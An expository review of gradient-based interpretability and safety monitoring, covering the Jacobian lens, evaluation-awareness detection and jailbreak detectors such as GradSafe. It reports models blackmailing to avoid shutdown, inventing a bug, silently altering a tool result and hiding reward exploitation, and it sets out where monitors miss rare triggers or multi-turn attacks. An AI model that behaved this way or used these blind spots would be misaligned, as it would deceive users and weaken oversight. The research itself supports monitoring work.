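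An operator who repeatedly analyses the same kind of prompt can also learn each component's typical error in advance. The researchers measured some attention heads on 50 calibration prompts, then corrected the average effects on 100 new prompts without further patching. On factual recall, this reduced the error by 75–79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They estimate that, where calibration helps, it saves more computation than it uses after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

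However, the learned correction increased the error by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they had measured mainly heads with large estimates. A correction calibrated on ordinary prompts could fail similarly if a jailbreak causes errors that those prompts didn't.

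## Does averaging gradients over many prompts help?

Averaging gradients over many prompts keeps the part that the prompts share and discards whatever is specific to one prompt. The clearest example is the Jacobian lens. Its readouts are informative from a little over a third of the way up a large language model, but mostly noise below that. Nobody has yet shown whether distance from the output causes the noise in early layers.

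### How the lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the lens for layer ℓ as an average Jacobian:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. E is an average over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h, an operator computes

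softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

W_U is the model's output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and norm is the final normalisation step. The highest-scoring tokens are those that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

For example, a model asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs has to work out that the animal is a spider. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, similar swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials, so the model often uses the directions the lens finds.

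Building the lens takes a lot of computation. Each passage needs one backward pass for every component of the residual stream, so a model with a width of 5,000 needs five million backward passes for 1,000 passages, although they can run in batches and each covers all the layers. *Jacobian Lens*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers ready-made lenses for some open models, so their operators can skip this step. Once the lens is built, a readout adds one matrix multiplication per layer to the ordinary forward pass. A monitor that watches for only a few words needs even less computation, because it only has to compare the activation with each word's direction. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the method's overhead, found that such monitoring adds almost no overhead during text generation when the dictionary is small.

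### What averaging can recover

Suppose the gradients at different prompts all have a mean square, or power, of 1, and any two have a correlation of ρ. Squaring the average of n gradients gives n² products. In n of them, a gradient multiplies itself, which gives 1 on average, and in the other n(n − 1), two different gradients multiply, which gives ρ. The power of the average is therefore

[n + n(n − 1)ρ] / n² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

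The first term is the part all the prompts share, and it doesn't depend on n. The second is leftover noise, which shrinks as n grows. The two are equal when n = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

The table applies this to correlations that Balduzzi and colleagues' theory gives for untrained networks.

| Network | Correlation ρ | Prompts needed for the shared part to equal the noise | Shared part of the average's power with 1,000 prompts |
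|---|---|---|---|
| Residual with batch normalisation, 100 layers | 0.1 | 9 | 99% |
| Residual without normalisation, 24 layers | 0.001 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| Plain, 24 layers | 1/2^24 | about 17 million | 0.006% |

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured ρ in the trained language models that people monitor. They show that averaging can recover a usable signal from weakly correlated gradients but not from fully shattered ones.

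Results from Sonnet 4.5 suggest that its gradients are far from fully shattered. Gurnee and colleagues built Jacobian lenses from different numbers of passages and tested how well each found unspoken intermediate words like "spider". They compared these lenses with two older readouts that don't use the Jacobian. The logit lens applies the output matrix directly to an activation, and the tuned lens first applies a linear map trained to predict the model's output. The Jacobian lens did better than both with only ten passages, and more passages improved it modestly.

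Ten passages contain 1,280 positions. If the shared part has to be at least as large as the noise for the lens to work, the correlation must be at least about 1/1,280, or 0.0008. This crude estimate is about 13,000 times the value for the 24-layer plain network. The correlation may not reach this minimum in every layer, because the test counted a word as found if it ranked highly at any layer.

Skip connections guarantee some of this agreement. They add the same identity matrix to every prompt's Jacobian, which averaging preserves. If everything else cancelled out, J_ℓ would be the identity and the Jacobian lens would give the same readouts as the logit lens. But the Jacobian lens did better on all six sets of test prompts, though only modestly on two, so the layers' own contributions must also agree to some extent between prompts.

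Even after averaging, the results depend on how the backward pass is computed. Including the model's last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier, so Gurnee and colleagues usually leave it out. They suspect that this layer mostly refines the next-token prediction. Freezing the attention pattern during the backward pass, as LibraGrad does, sometimes produced directions with a stronger effect on the output.

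### Which directions survive the average?

A single correlation hides large differences between directions in the residual stream. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength with which the lens responds to a direction v is a product of three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is high if the effect stays the same from one later position to the next, and context coherence, ρ_c, is high if the effect is the same in different contexts. If the effects in all contexts are equally large and have a pairwise correlation of ρ, then ρ_c = √ρ. ρ_c is therefore 0.32 when ρ is 0.1 and 1/4,096 when ρ is 1/2^24.

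Averaging can therefore remove a strong effect from the lens while keeping a weaker one. For example, a direction with an effect of +3 in half of all contexts and −3 in the other half averages to zero, while a direction with an effect of +1 in every context averages to +1.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the formula on two-layer transformers that had to track three hidden variables. In one experiment, a marker in the input sometimes reversed the meaning of the evidence about a variable. It did so half the time for one variable, an eighth of the time for another and never for the third. The lens ranked the three in the predicted order, with the never-reversed variable first, although these results were noisier than those for the other two factors. The context coherence of the variable reversed half the time was much higher than the theory predicted for an ideal predictor. The transformer may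 have learned to translate the evidence into a common form, which would make its gradients agree more than the task requires.

The average can also be unlike any of the Jacobians in it. Suppose one prompt's Jacobian doubles the first component of an activation and erases the second, while another's does the reverse. Their average leaves both components unchanged, which neither Jacobian does. Ostrow and colleagues found a similar mismatch in four open language models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. They computed 768 Jacobians from the middle of each model to its last layer, and how strongly the average passed on different directions did not match how strongly the individual Jacobians did. So the lens doesn't show a typical prompt's Jacobian with the noise removed.

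### Why are the early layers hard to read?

Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and gave their positions as percentages of the model's depth.

| Position | What the Jacobian lens shows |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | Mostly noise |
| 38–58% | Intermediate concepts, many of which the logit lens misses |
| 62–92% | Intermediate concepts, in growing agreement with the logit lens |
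| Above 92% | Mainly the next token |

Several statistics change together at about 38% depth. The scores concentrate on a few words, and the top word starts to persist from one position to the next. The noise below this depth could arise because those layers are far from the output or because they lack content that words could express.

An experiment that doesn't rely on the lens supports the second explanation. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The model's own processing therefore changes at about the depth where the readouts become clear.

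The lens also picks up some information before that point. When the input was clearly one country, the country's name started to appear in the readout after only a few layers. The tuned lens's training doesn't send gradients through the layers above the one it reads, yet in the first third of the model, its entire gain over the logit lens came from a constant that is the same for every input. So a readout with no chain of Jacobians couldn't extract much from these layers either.

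Shattering is a poor explanation for the early noise. If the layers' contributions were unrelated from prompt to prompt, averaging would mostly cancel them, leaving the identity matrix plus noise spread over many dimensions. But the early lens directions are nearly at right angles to those of the logit lens and lie mostly within a small part of the residual stream. A few directions seem to dominate the average. Gurnee and colleagues mention that some prompts have unusually large Jacobians, so outliers could be partly responsible.

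Distance from the output could still matter in another way. In the simplest version of Ostrow and colleagues' theory, a direction's effect grows or shrinks as e^(Tχ), where T is the number of layers to the output and χ is the direction's growth rate. A direction with a growth rate of 0.1 would outweigh one with a rate of zero by a factor of about 7 after 20 layers and 400 after 60. A few fast-growing directions would therefore dominate the lens more at layers further from the output, which fits the pattern in Sonnet 4.5. But many late layers in trained models are close to the identity, which would weaken this effect. Ostrow and colleagues didn't examine the early layers of any large model, so their analysis suggests a mechanism but doesn't show that it operates there.

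The percentages are not enough to answer the question because they don't give the number of layers between the 38% mark and the output. A better test would build lenses for models that differ only in depth. If distance from the output is the cause, readouts should become clear at a fixed number of layers before the output. If the cause is that early layers are still processing the input, readouts should become clear at a fixed number of layers after the input, regardless of how many layers follow.

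It is also unclear how large a model has to be for the lens to work. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large production models. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2.

### Detecting unspoken awareness of a test

The most direct safety use of the lens is detecting signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to try to prevent its own shutdown. As the model read the emails, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. They then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments from the activations and ran the scenario 180 times.

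The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13. These directions therefore influenced the model's behavior, which a probe that only detects the same information could not have shown. However, some of the change could come from general disruption, because the comparison was with unaltered runs rather than runs that had lost unrelated words.

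To turn the lens into a detector, the researchers scored how strongly the words "fictional" and "simulation" appeared, compared with 100 unrelated words. They checked these scores against a different tool, which describes activations in sentences and had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness. The lens score separated flagged from unflagged positions with a ROC-AUC of 0.853, which is the chance that a random flagged position scores higher than a random unflagged one. Guessing would give 0.5.

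A detector with this ROC-AUC would still raise many false alarms because the flagged positions are rare. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that catches 115 of the 198 positions also catches about 9,400 others. Also, the comparison measures agreement between two interpretability tools, either of which could be wrong.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an independent test with a more objective label. Donnelly and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They built the lens from the original model, so it contained no information about the symbol's new meaning. They tried 22 ways of scoring evaluation-related words, averaging each score over layers 24 to 58. The table gives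 the ROC-AUC just before the model starts to reason.

| Test set | Anthropic's readout | Best of the 22 readouts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that no method they tested is reliable. Even the 0.717 is probably too high, because it comes from the readout that did best on the test data. The BBH result is especially doubtful because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with a ROC-AUC of 0.973.

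Poor gradients are unlikely to be the main problem, because methods that don't use the Jacobian did no better. The best of ten linear probes reached a median of 0.661, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632. Anthropic's readout may be poorly suited to the task. The trained model mostly used the symbol when a prompt looked like an exam question, whereas words like "fictional" fit a staged scenario better. The readings also came before the model had reasoned about the prompt, so they could miss any suspicion that arose later.

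### Danger and unstated reasoning

The lens can show that a model has detected a danger before it starts to reply. In one example, a user says they took a dose of Tylenol and the pain has gone. Partway through that sentence, the lens shows "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" if it was 8,000 mg, an overdose. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with ten prompts in which users innocently described hazards, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. Words like "danger" and "toxic" typically ranked at or near the top while the model was still processing the prompt. These words typically did not rank that high in the model before its assistant training, although its replies gave similar warnings. Ten examples are too few to estimate how often such a monitor would miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

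Another use is to compare what a model writes with what the lens shows. During one coding session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" when it wrote the word "add", before it had written any word related to deception.

Such words need careful interpretation. In another session, a tool returned a wrong result, and Opus 4.6 replaced it with the correct value without telling the user. The lens showed "hiding" before the result came back and "secret" just after. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to instructions that described tool calls as private. A monitor that searched for suspicious words would therefore have raised an alarm before the model had concealed anything.

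The lens can also reveal persistent aims. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies to ordinary requests, including simple arithmetic, but never showed them in a model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the trained model, so the average Jacobian added information here.

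An automated investigator did fairly well with lens readouts. It judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was computing in six transcripts, and was scored out of ten for accuracy and evidence. On four transcripts, it did about as well with the lens as with the tool that describes activations in sentences. On the other two, it did much worse with the lens, scoring 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9. The comparison favours the sentence tool, because the researchers used that tool's output to decide which claims were true.

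### What an average cannot show about one prompt

The lens translates an activation from the prompt under investigation using a Jacobian computed from 1,000 other passages. It therefore shows the activation's usual effect, which may differ from its effect in this prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated the difference with eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often across four tasks: naming the language, naming an author who wrote in it, continuing the text, and spotting a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers to the first two tasks, but the model still continued the text in Spanish and spotted the foreign sentence. The readouts alone would not have shown which tasks depended on the word.

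A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued fixed-width text, it broke lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. Yet almost no numbers appeared in the lens unless a question required the model to count the characters. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could likewise become so well practised that the lens doesn't show it.

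Averaging can also hide rare effects, which is a problem for safety monitoring. Suppose a direction strongly affects the output only when a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. If one passage in 1,000 contains the trigger, the effect shrinks to a thousandth of its size in the average, and it does not appear at all if no passage contains the trigger. Adding more ordinary passages would not help. An operator could build a separate lens from prompts that resemble the suspected trigger, but would first need some idea of what to look for.

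To find out whether a concept matters in a particular prompt, the operator has to remove the concept's direction, or swap it for another, and run the model on that prompt again. This takes one more forward pass and no gradients, because the lens has already supplied the direction.

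## Do gradient-based safety detectors fail because of depth?

On the evidence so far, depth is probably not why gradient-based safety detectors fail. GradSafe, a well-known detector of this kind, has failed badly in several tests, but most of those tests changed the prompts or the model's safety training and kept the number of layers the same. In the one comparison between models of different depths, GradSafe did worse on the shallower model. Nobody appears to have tested such a detector on models that differ only in depth.

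### How GradSafe works

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the conjecture that making a safety-trained model comply with unsafe requests, which it normally refuses, would mean undoing part of its safety training. If so, different unsafe requests should call for similar changes to the weights, and safe requests for different ones.

GradSafe adds the word "Sure" after a prompt, as if the model had started to comply. It then computes the loss L, which is high when the model gives "Sure" a low probability, and runs a backward pass to get the gradient of L with respect to the weights.

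GradSafe uses only some of the weights. To select them, Xie and colleagues took two unsafe and two safe prompts and cut each matrix of gradients into its rows and columns, which they call slices. For every slice, they averaged the gradients of the two unsafe prompts to get a reference. They computed the cosine similarity between each prompt's gradient and the reference, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. They kept the slices where the unsafe prompts' average similarity exceeded that of the safe prompts by more than 1.

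The score of a new prompt is its average similarity to the stored references:

score = average over kept slices of cos(∇L, reference)

GradSafe flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold, which Xie and colleagues set at 0.25. Suppose a slice has two weights and its reference is (3, 4). A gradient of (6, 8) has a similarity of 1, and a gradient of (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. Similarity depends only on the gradient's direction, so gradients that shrink or grow with depth don't change the score.

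Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and equals the share of prompts that are unsafe for a detector that guesses at random. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, random guessing would score 0.44. GradSafe scored 0.936, compared with 0.889 for Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples to detect unsafe content. On ToxicChat, which consists of real user prompts, GradSafe scored 0.755 and Llama Guard scored 0.635.

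On the version of Llama 2 without safety training, GradSafe's AUPRC on XSTest fell to 0.574. That version also has 32 layers, so a gradient-based detector can fail almost completely for a reason unrelated to depth. AUPRC also depends on the choice of reply. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" gave 0.914, while the neutral "I" gave 0.687.

### What GradSafe's success implies about shattering

GradSafe relies on different prompts having similar gradients, and shattering destroys that similarity. If the gradients in Llama 2 had shattered completely, a new unsafe prompt's gradient would be no closer to the reference gradients than a safe prompt's. GradSafe's success is therefore evidence against severe shattering in that 32-layer model, though this is an inference, because Xie and colleagues did not measure shattering.

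GradSafe works only if at least the signs of the gradients agree, so its signal cannot come solely from the ordinary activations that weight gradients also contain. About 80% of the slices GradSafe keeps are rows of the gradient matrix, and each row is one unit's gradient multiplied by all the activations entering that unit. The sign of the unit's gradient determines whether the row points along those activations or directly away from them. If the signs were random, the similarities would cancel out when averaged over many rows.

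Xie and colleagues don't report which layers contain the selected weights, so it is harder to say how far from the output this agreement extends. Their total of 2,498,560 slices matches the number of rows and columns in the attention and feed-forward matrices of all 32 layers, so the search covered the full depth. They kept 11.8% of the rows. Each layer has the same number of rows, so the selected rows must come from at least four layers. Those could be the last four, which gradients reach after passing through few layers.

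The published percentages allow a rough check of the other layers. A column contains the gradients of many units multiplied by a single activation, so its direction depends mainly on the gradients. The reference is the average of only two unsafe prompts, and two unrelated gradients of equal length each have a similarity of 0.71 to their average. Safe prompts with unrelated gradients would have a similarity of about 0 to the reference. Complete shattering would therefore give almost every column a gap between 0.5 and 0.71, depending on the lengths of the gradients. In fact, 27% of columns had a gap of 0.5 or less, and 3.5% had a gap above 1.

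These columns must come from at least ten layers, since every layer has the same number of columns. So gradients at different prompts probably remain related well below the last few layers. The check is not conclusive because a few very large values in a column could produce extreme similarities by chance. The four prompts also shared the same instructions and reply, which makes agreement more likely than for arbitrary inputs.

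### Variations on the method

Several later detectors depend less on gradients keeping their direction. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced GradCoo, which ignores the signs of the gradients by taking absolute values. It rescales these within each attention or feed-forward component and compares the result with both safe and unsafe references. This raised the AUPRC from 0.755 to 0.789 on ToxicChat and from 0.936 to 0.955 on XSTest.

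GradCoo's success is weaker evidence against shattering than GradSafe's, because GradCoo would count two gradients as similar if they are large at the same weights, even if their signs are unrelated. This can happen, for example, when the same activations are large.

*SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) also uses "Sure" but takes gradients only from the five transformer layers nearest the output, so the backward pass can stop after five layers however deep the model is. It records the positions of each neuron's 200 largest gradients but not their values, then compresses the resulting pattern and passes it to a trained classifier.

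*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) detects jailbreaks without a backward pass. The detector generates ten replies to a prompt and rejects the prompt if more than half of them are refusals. Otherwise, it adds small random changes to the prompt's word vectors, generates more replies and estimates how steeply the refusal rate changes. It treats a steep slope as a sign of a jailbreak. With ten random changes, the procedure needs up to 110 replies.

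Gradient Cuff caught 88.3% of jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 74.3% on Vicuna-7B, while rejecting 2.2% and 3.4% of benign prompts. Without the slope test, it caught 69.8% and 29.6%. The slope test helps, but it may not be measuring a gradient. If a model refuses a prompt one time in five, the number of refusals in ten replies varies by chance between batches, so the detector would register a slope even if the changes to the word vectors had no effect.

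Shattering affects Gradient Cuff less directly than GradSafe, because Gradient Cuff uses the size of the gradient at one prompt and never compares gradients between prompts. If deeper models generally had larger gradients, an operator could compensate by raising the threshold.

Padakandla and colleagues compared the three detectors using the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most unsafe prompts and raises few false alarms. They used Llama 2 7B for the first two datasets and Llama 3 8B for the others.

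| Prompts | GradSafe | Gradient Cuff | SafeQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.71 | – | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.90 | – | 0.85 |
| WildJailbreak (persuasive prompts) | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| WordGame (harmful words disguised) | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The comparison doesn't show that the last five layers are the best to read. SafeQuant's classifier trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled prompts, while GradSafe had only four. For the last two datasets, SafeQuant's training prompts also came from the same collection as the test prompts. When SafeQuant kept randomly chosen gradients instead of the largest ones, its F1 score was almost the same on WildJailbreak (0.84) but much lower on WordGame (0.65).

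False alarms can make a model less useful. Llama 3 answered 54.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both on its own and with SafeQuant. With GradSafe, it answered only 42.6% correctly, presumably because the detector blocked harmless questions.

### GradSafe in conversations

All of these tests used single prompts. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi et al., 2026) tested GradSafe on harmful requests spread over several turns. It applied GradSafe to a sliding window of one or more user messages and gave each conversation the highest score of any window. It excluded the model's replies because the detector is supposed to act before the model answers.

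The attacks were 537 conversations written by people, and the target model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The researchers compared the attacks with 183 synthetic benign conversations about topics such as cooking and travel. They also compared them with 2,000 real benign conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, chosen to match the attacks in length.

With a three-message window, the ROC-AUC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations and 0.76 against the real ones. At the same threshold, the false alarm rate was 8.7% on the synthetic conversations and 90.9% on the real ones. Scoring one message at a time worked best on real conversations, with a ROC-AUC of 0.81, but it still caught only about half of the attacks when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of benign conversations.

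Sheta and colleagues also repeated the test with 149 successful attacks that another language model generated, and with a different target model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen, they built new references and reselected the weights. The table shows how each change affected the ROC-AUC, using real benign conversations except where noted.

| What changed | ROC-AUC | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic to real benign conversations (three-message window) | 0.98 → 0.76 | 32 |
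| One message at a time to the whole conversation at once | 0.81 → 0.74 | 32 |
| Human-written to generated attacks (one message) | 0.81 → 0.50 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen2.5-7B (one message) | 0.81 → 0.56 | 32 → 28 |

### Weighing the explanations

Depth cannot explain the changes in the first three rows, since they all used the same model. The drop from synthetic to real conversations has at least two causes. First, real users write emotional, technical or policy-sensitive messages that can resemble attacks, and some of the WildChat conversations contain jailbreak templates. Second, the real conversations were generally longer, and a longer conversation has more windows and so more chances of a high score. Most of the synthetic conversations had only two turns, while almost two-thirds of the real ones had at least four user messages.

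Sheta and colleagues explain the harm from longer windows as dilution. Suppose the unsafe part of a request produces a gradient of length 1 along the reference, and the surrounding messages add a gradient of length b at right angles to it. The similarity to the reference is then

1 / √(1 + b²)

which falls from 1 to 0.71 when b is 1, and to 0.32 when b is 3. This could happen in a network of any depth. Dilution may not be general, however, because on Qwen the whole-conversation version did best, with a ROC-AUC of 0.59.

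On the generated attacks, the three-message window had a ROC-AUC of 0.31, meaning that successful attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. Sheta and colleagues found that the user messages in these attacks were mostly formal and neutral, and that the unsafe content typically appeared in the model's replies. GradSafe never processes those replies, so better gradients could not recover the information in them.

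The drop on Qwen is the opposite of what we would expect if depth were responsible, since Qwen2.5-7B has four fewer layers than Llama 3.1 8B. The two models also differ in width, training data and safety training. Safety training is a plausible cause, because GradSafe barely worked on Llama 2 without it. Sheta and colleagues suggest that Qwen's safety-related gradients may be organised differently.

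Qwen's gradients may still contain a usable signal despite GradSafe's failure. Yang and colleagues report that GradCoo works across several base models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their prompts were single messages from XSTest, an easier test, but the result suggests that GradSafe's use of signed similarity may be part of the problem. Attribution patching also did unusually badly on the closely related Qwen2-7B, though nobody has shown that the two failures have the same cause.

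The results on Llama 3.1 also limit what GradSafe's success can show about shattering. The best threshold on synthetic conversations was a similarity of only 0.02, compared with the 0.25 that Xie and colleagues used for Llama 2. Both models have 32 layers, so the number of layers does not explain the difference, and the two experiments differed in other ways. A similarity of 0.02 over thousands of weights can be well above chance, but it is still weak. Gradients in Llama 3.1 may have lost much of their correlation while keeping enough to rank many attacks above benign conversations.

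GradCoo's tests don't settle the effect of depth either. Besides Qwen, the base models include Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-It, so they range only from 28 to 32 layers and come from three different developers. A proper test would give the same safety training to models that differ only in their number of layers. A test that needs less compute would report GradSafe's similarities layer by layer for a single model, using gradients GradSafe already computes. If the similarities fell steadily towards the input for every choice of prompts, distance from the output would be a likely cause.

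### Detectors that need only a forward pass

An operator worried about depth can avoid the backward pass by reading activations or intermediate predictions instead, which usually adds less overhead as well. *SoK* (2025), an evaluation of jailbreak safeguards, defines this overhead as the extra delay and the increase in peak GPU memory. GradSafe's overhead is mainly memory. A backward pass must store or recompute activations from every layer it crosses, so this overhead tends to rise with depth even if accuracy does not fall.

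*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that detectors relying on a model's internal features add substantial delay. It reports low delay and memory use for its own detector, which needs no gradients. The detector has a model grade a prompt's maliciousness and harmlessness from 0 to 9 in separate queries, then combines the probabilities the model assigns to each digit.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) compares detectors for a language model that processes encrypted text. GradSafe added about 110 GiB of memory, while JBShield, which reads activations, added about 5 GiB. Both ran on a second GPU and finished before the model had written its 200-token reply, so neither delayed the answer.

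There is less evidence about relative accuracy. GradSafe beat Llama Guard, which needs only a forward pass, on single prompts and on the human-written conversations, where Llama Guard's ROC-AUC was 0.45 with a three-message window. But Llama Guard is designed to check replies as well as prompts, and Sheta and colleagues withheld the replies. Llama Guard also classifies text, so these results don't show how GradSafe compares with detectors that use the target model's activations.

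Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, apply the logit lens at eight layers of a model to get a next-token prediction at every position in the prompt. They compute the entropy of each prediction, which is high when the model is uncertain, and check whether entropy tends to rise or fall along the prompt. This trend separated harmful from benign prompts better than the average entropy did.

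In models of 28, 32 and 36 layers, the signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker in the last one. A forward-pass detector can read those middle layers directly, whereas a gradient has to travel back to them from the output. *HiddenDetect* (2025) found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Its detector, which reads hidden states, worked best when it focused on layers 16 to 29 and performed much worse without them. In a deeper model, an operator would have to find the useful layers again.

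Reading activations doesn't remove the other problems that affected GradSafe. In the entropy study, harmful prompts lowered entropy in Llama and Qwen but raised it in Gemma, so an operator has to calibrate the detector for each model. Benign prompts written in the style of harmful ones were also harder to distinguish from harmful prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector, and they didn't check whether the harmful prompts produced harmful answers.

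Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, also used their detector to choose which layers a model should skip. They trained a separate classifier for each layer to distinguish jailbreaks from benign prompts, then made the model skip the layers with the strongest jailbreak signals. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training disabled, this blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. Skipping whole layers may disrupt more than the jailbreak, but it tests the detector's findings without using a gradient.
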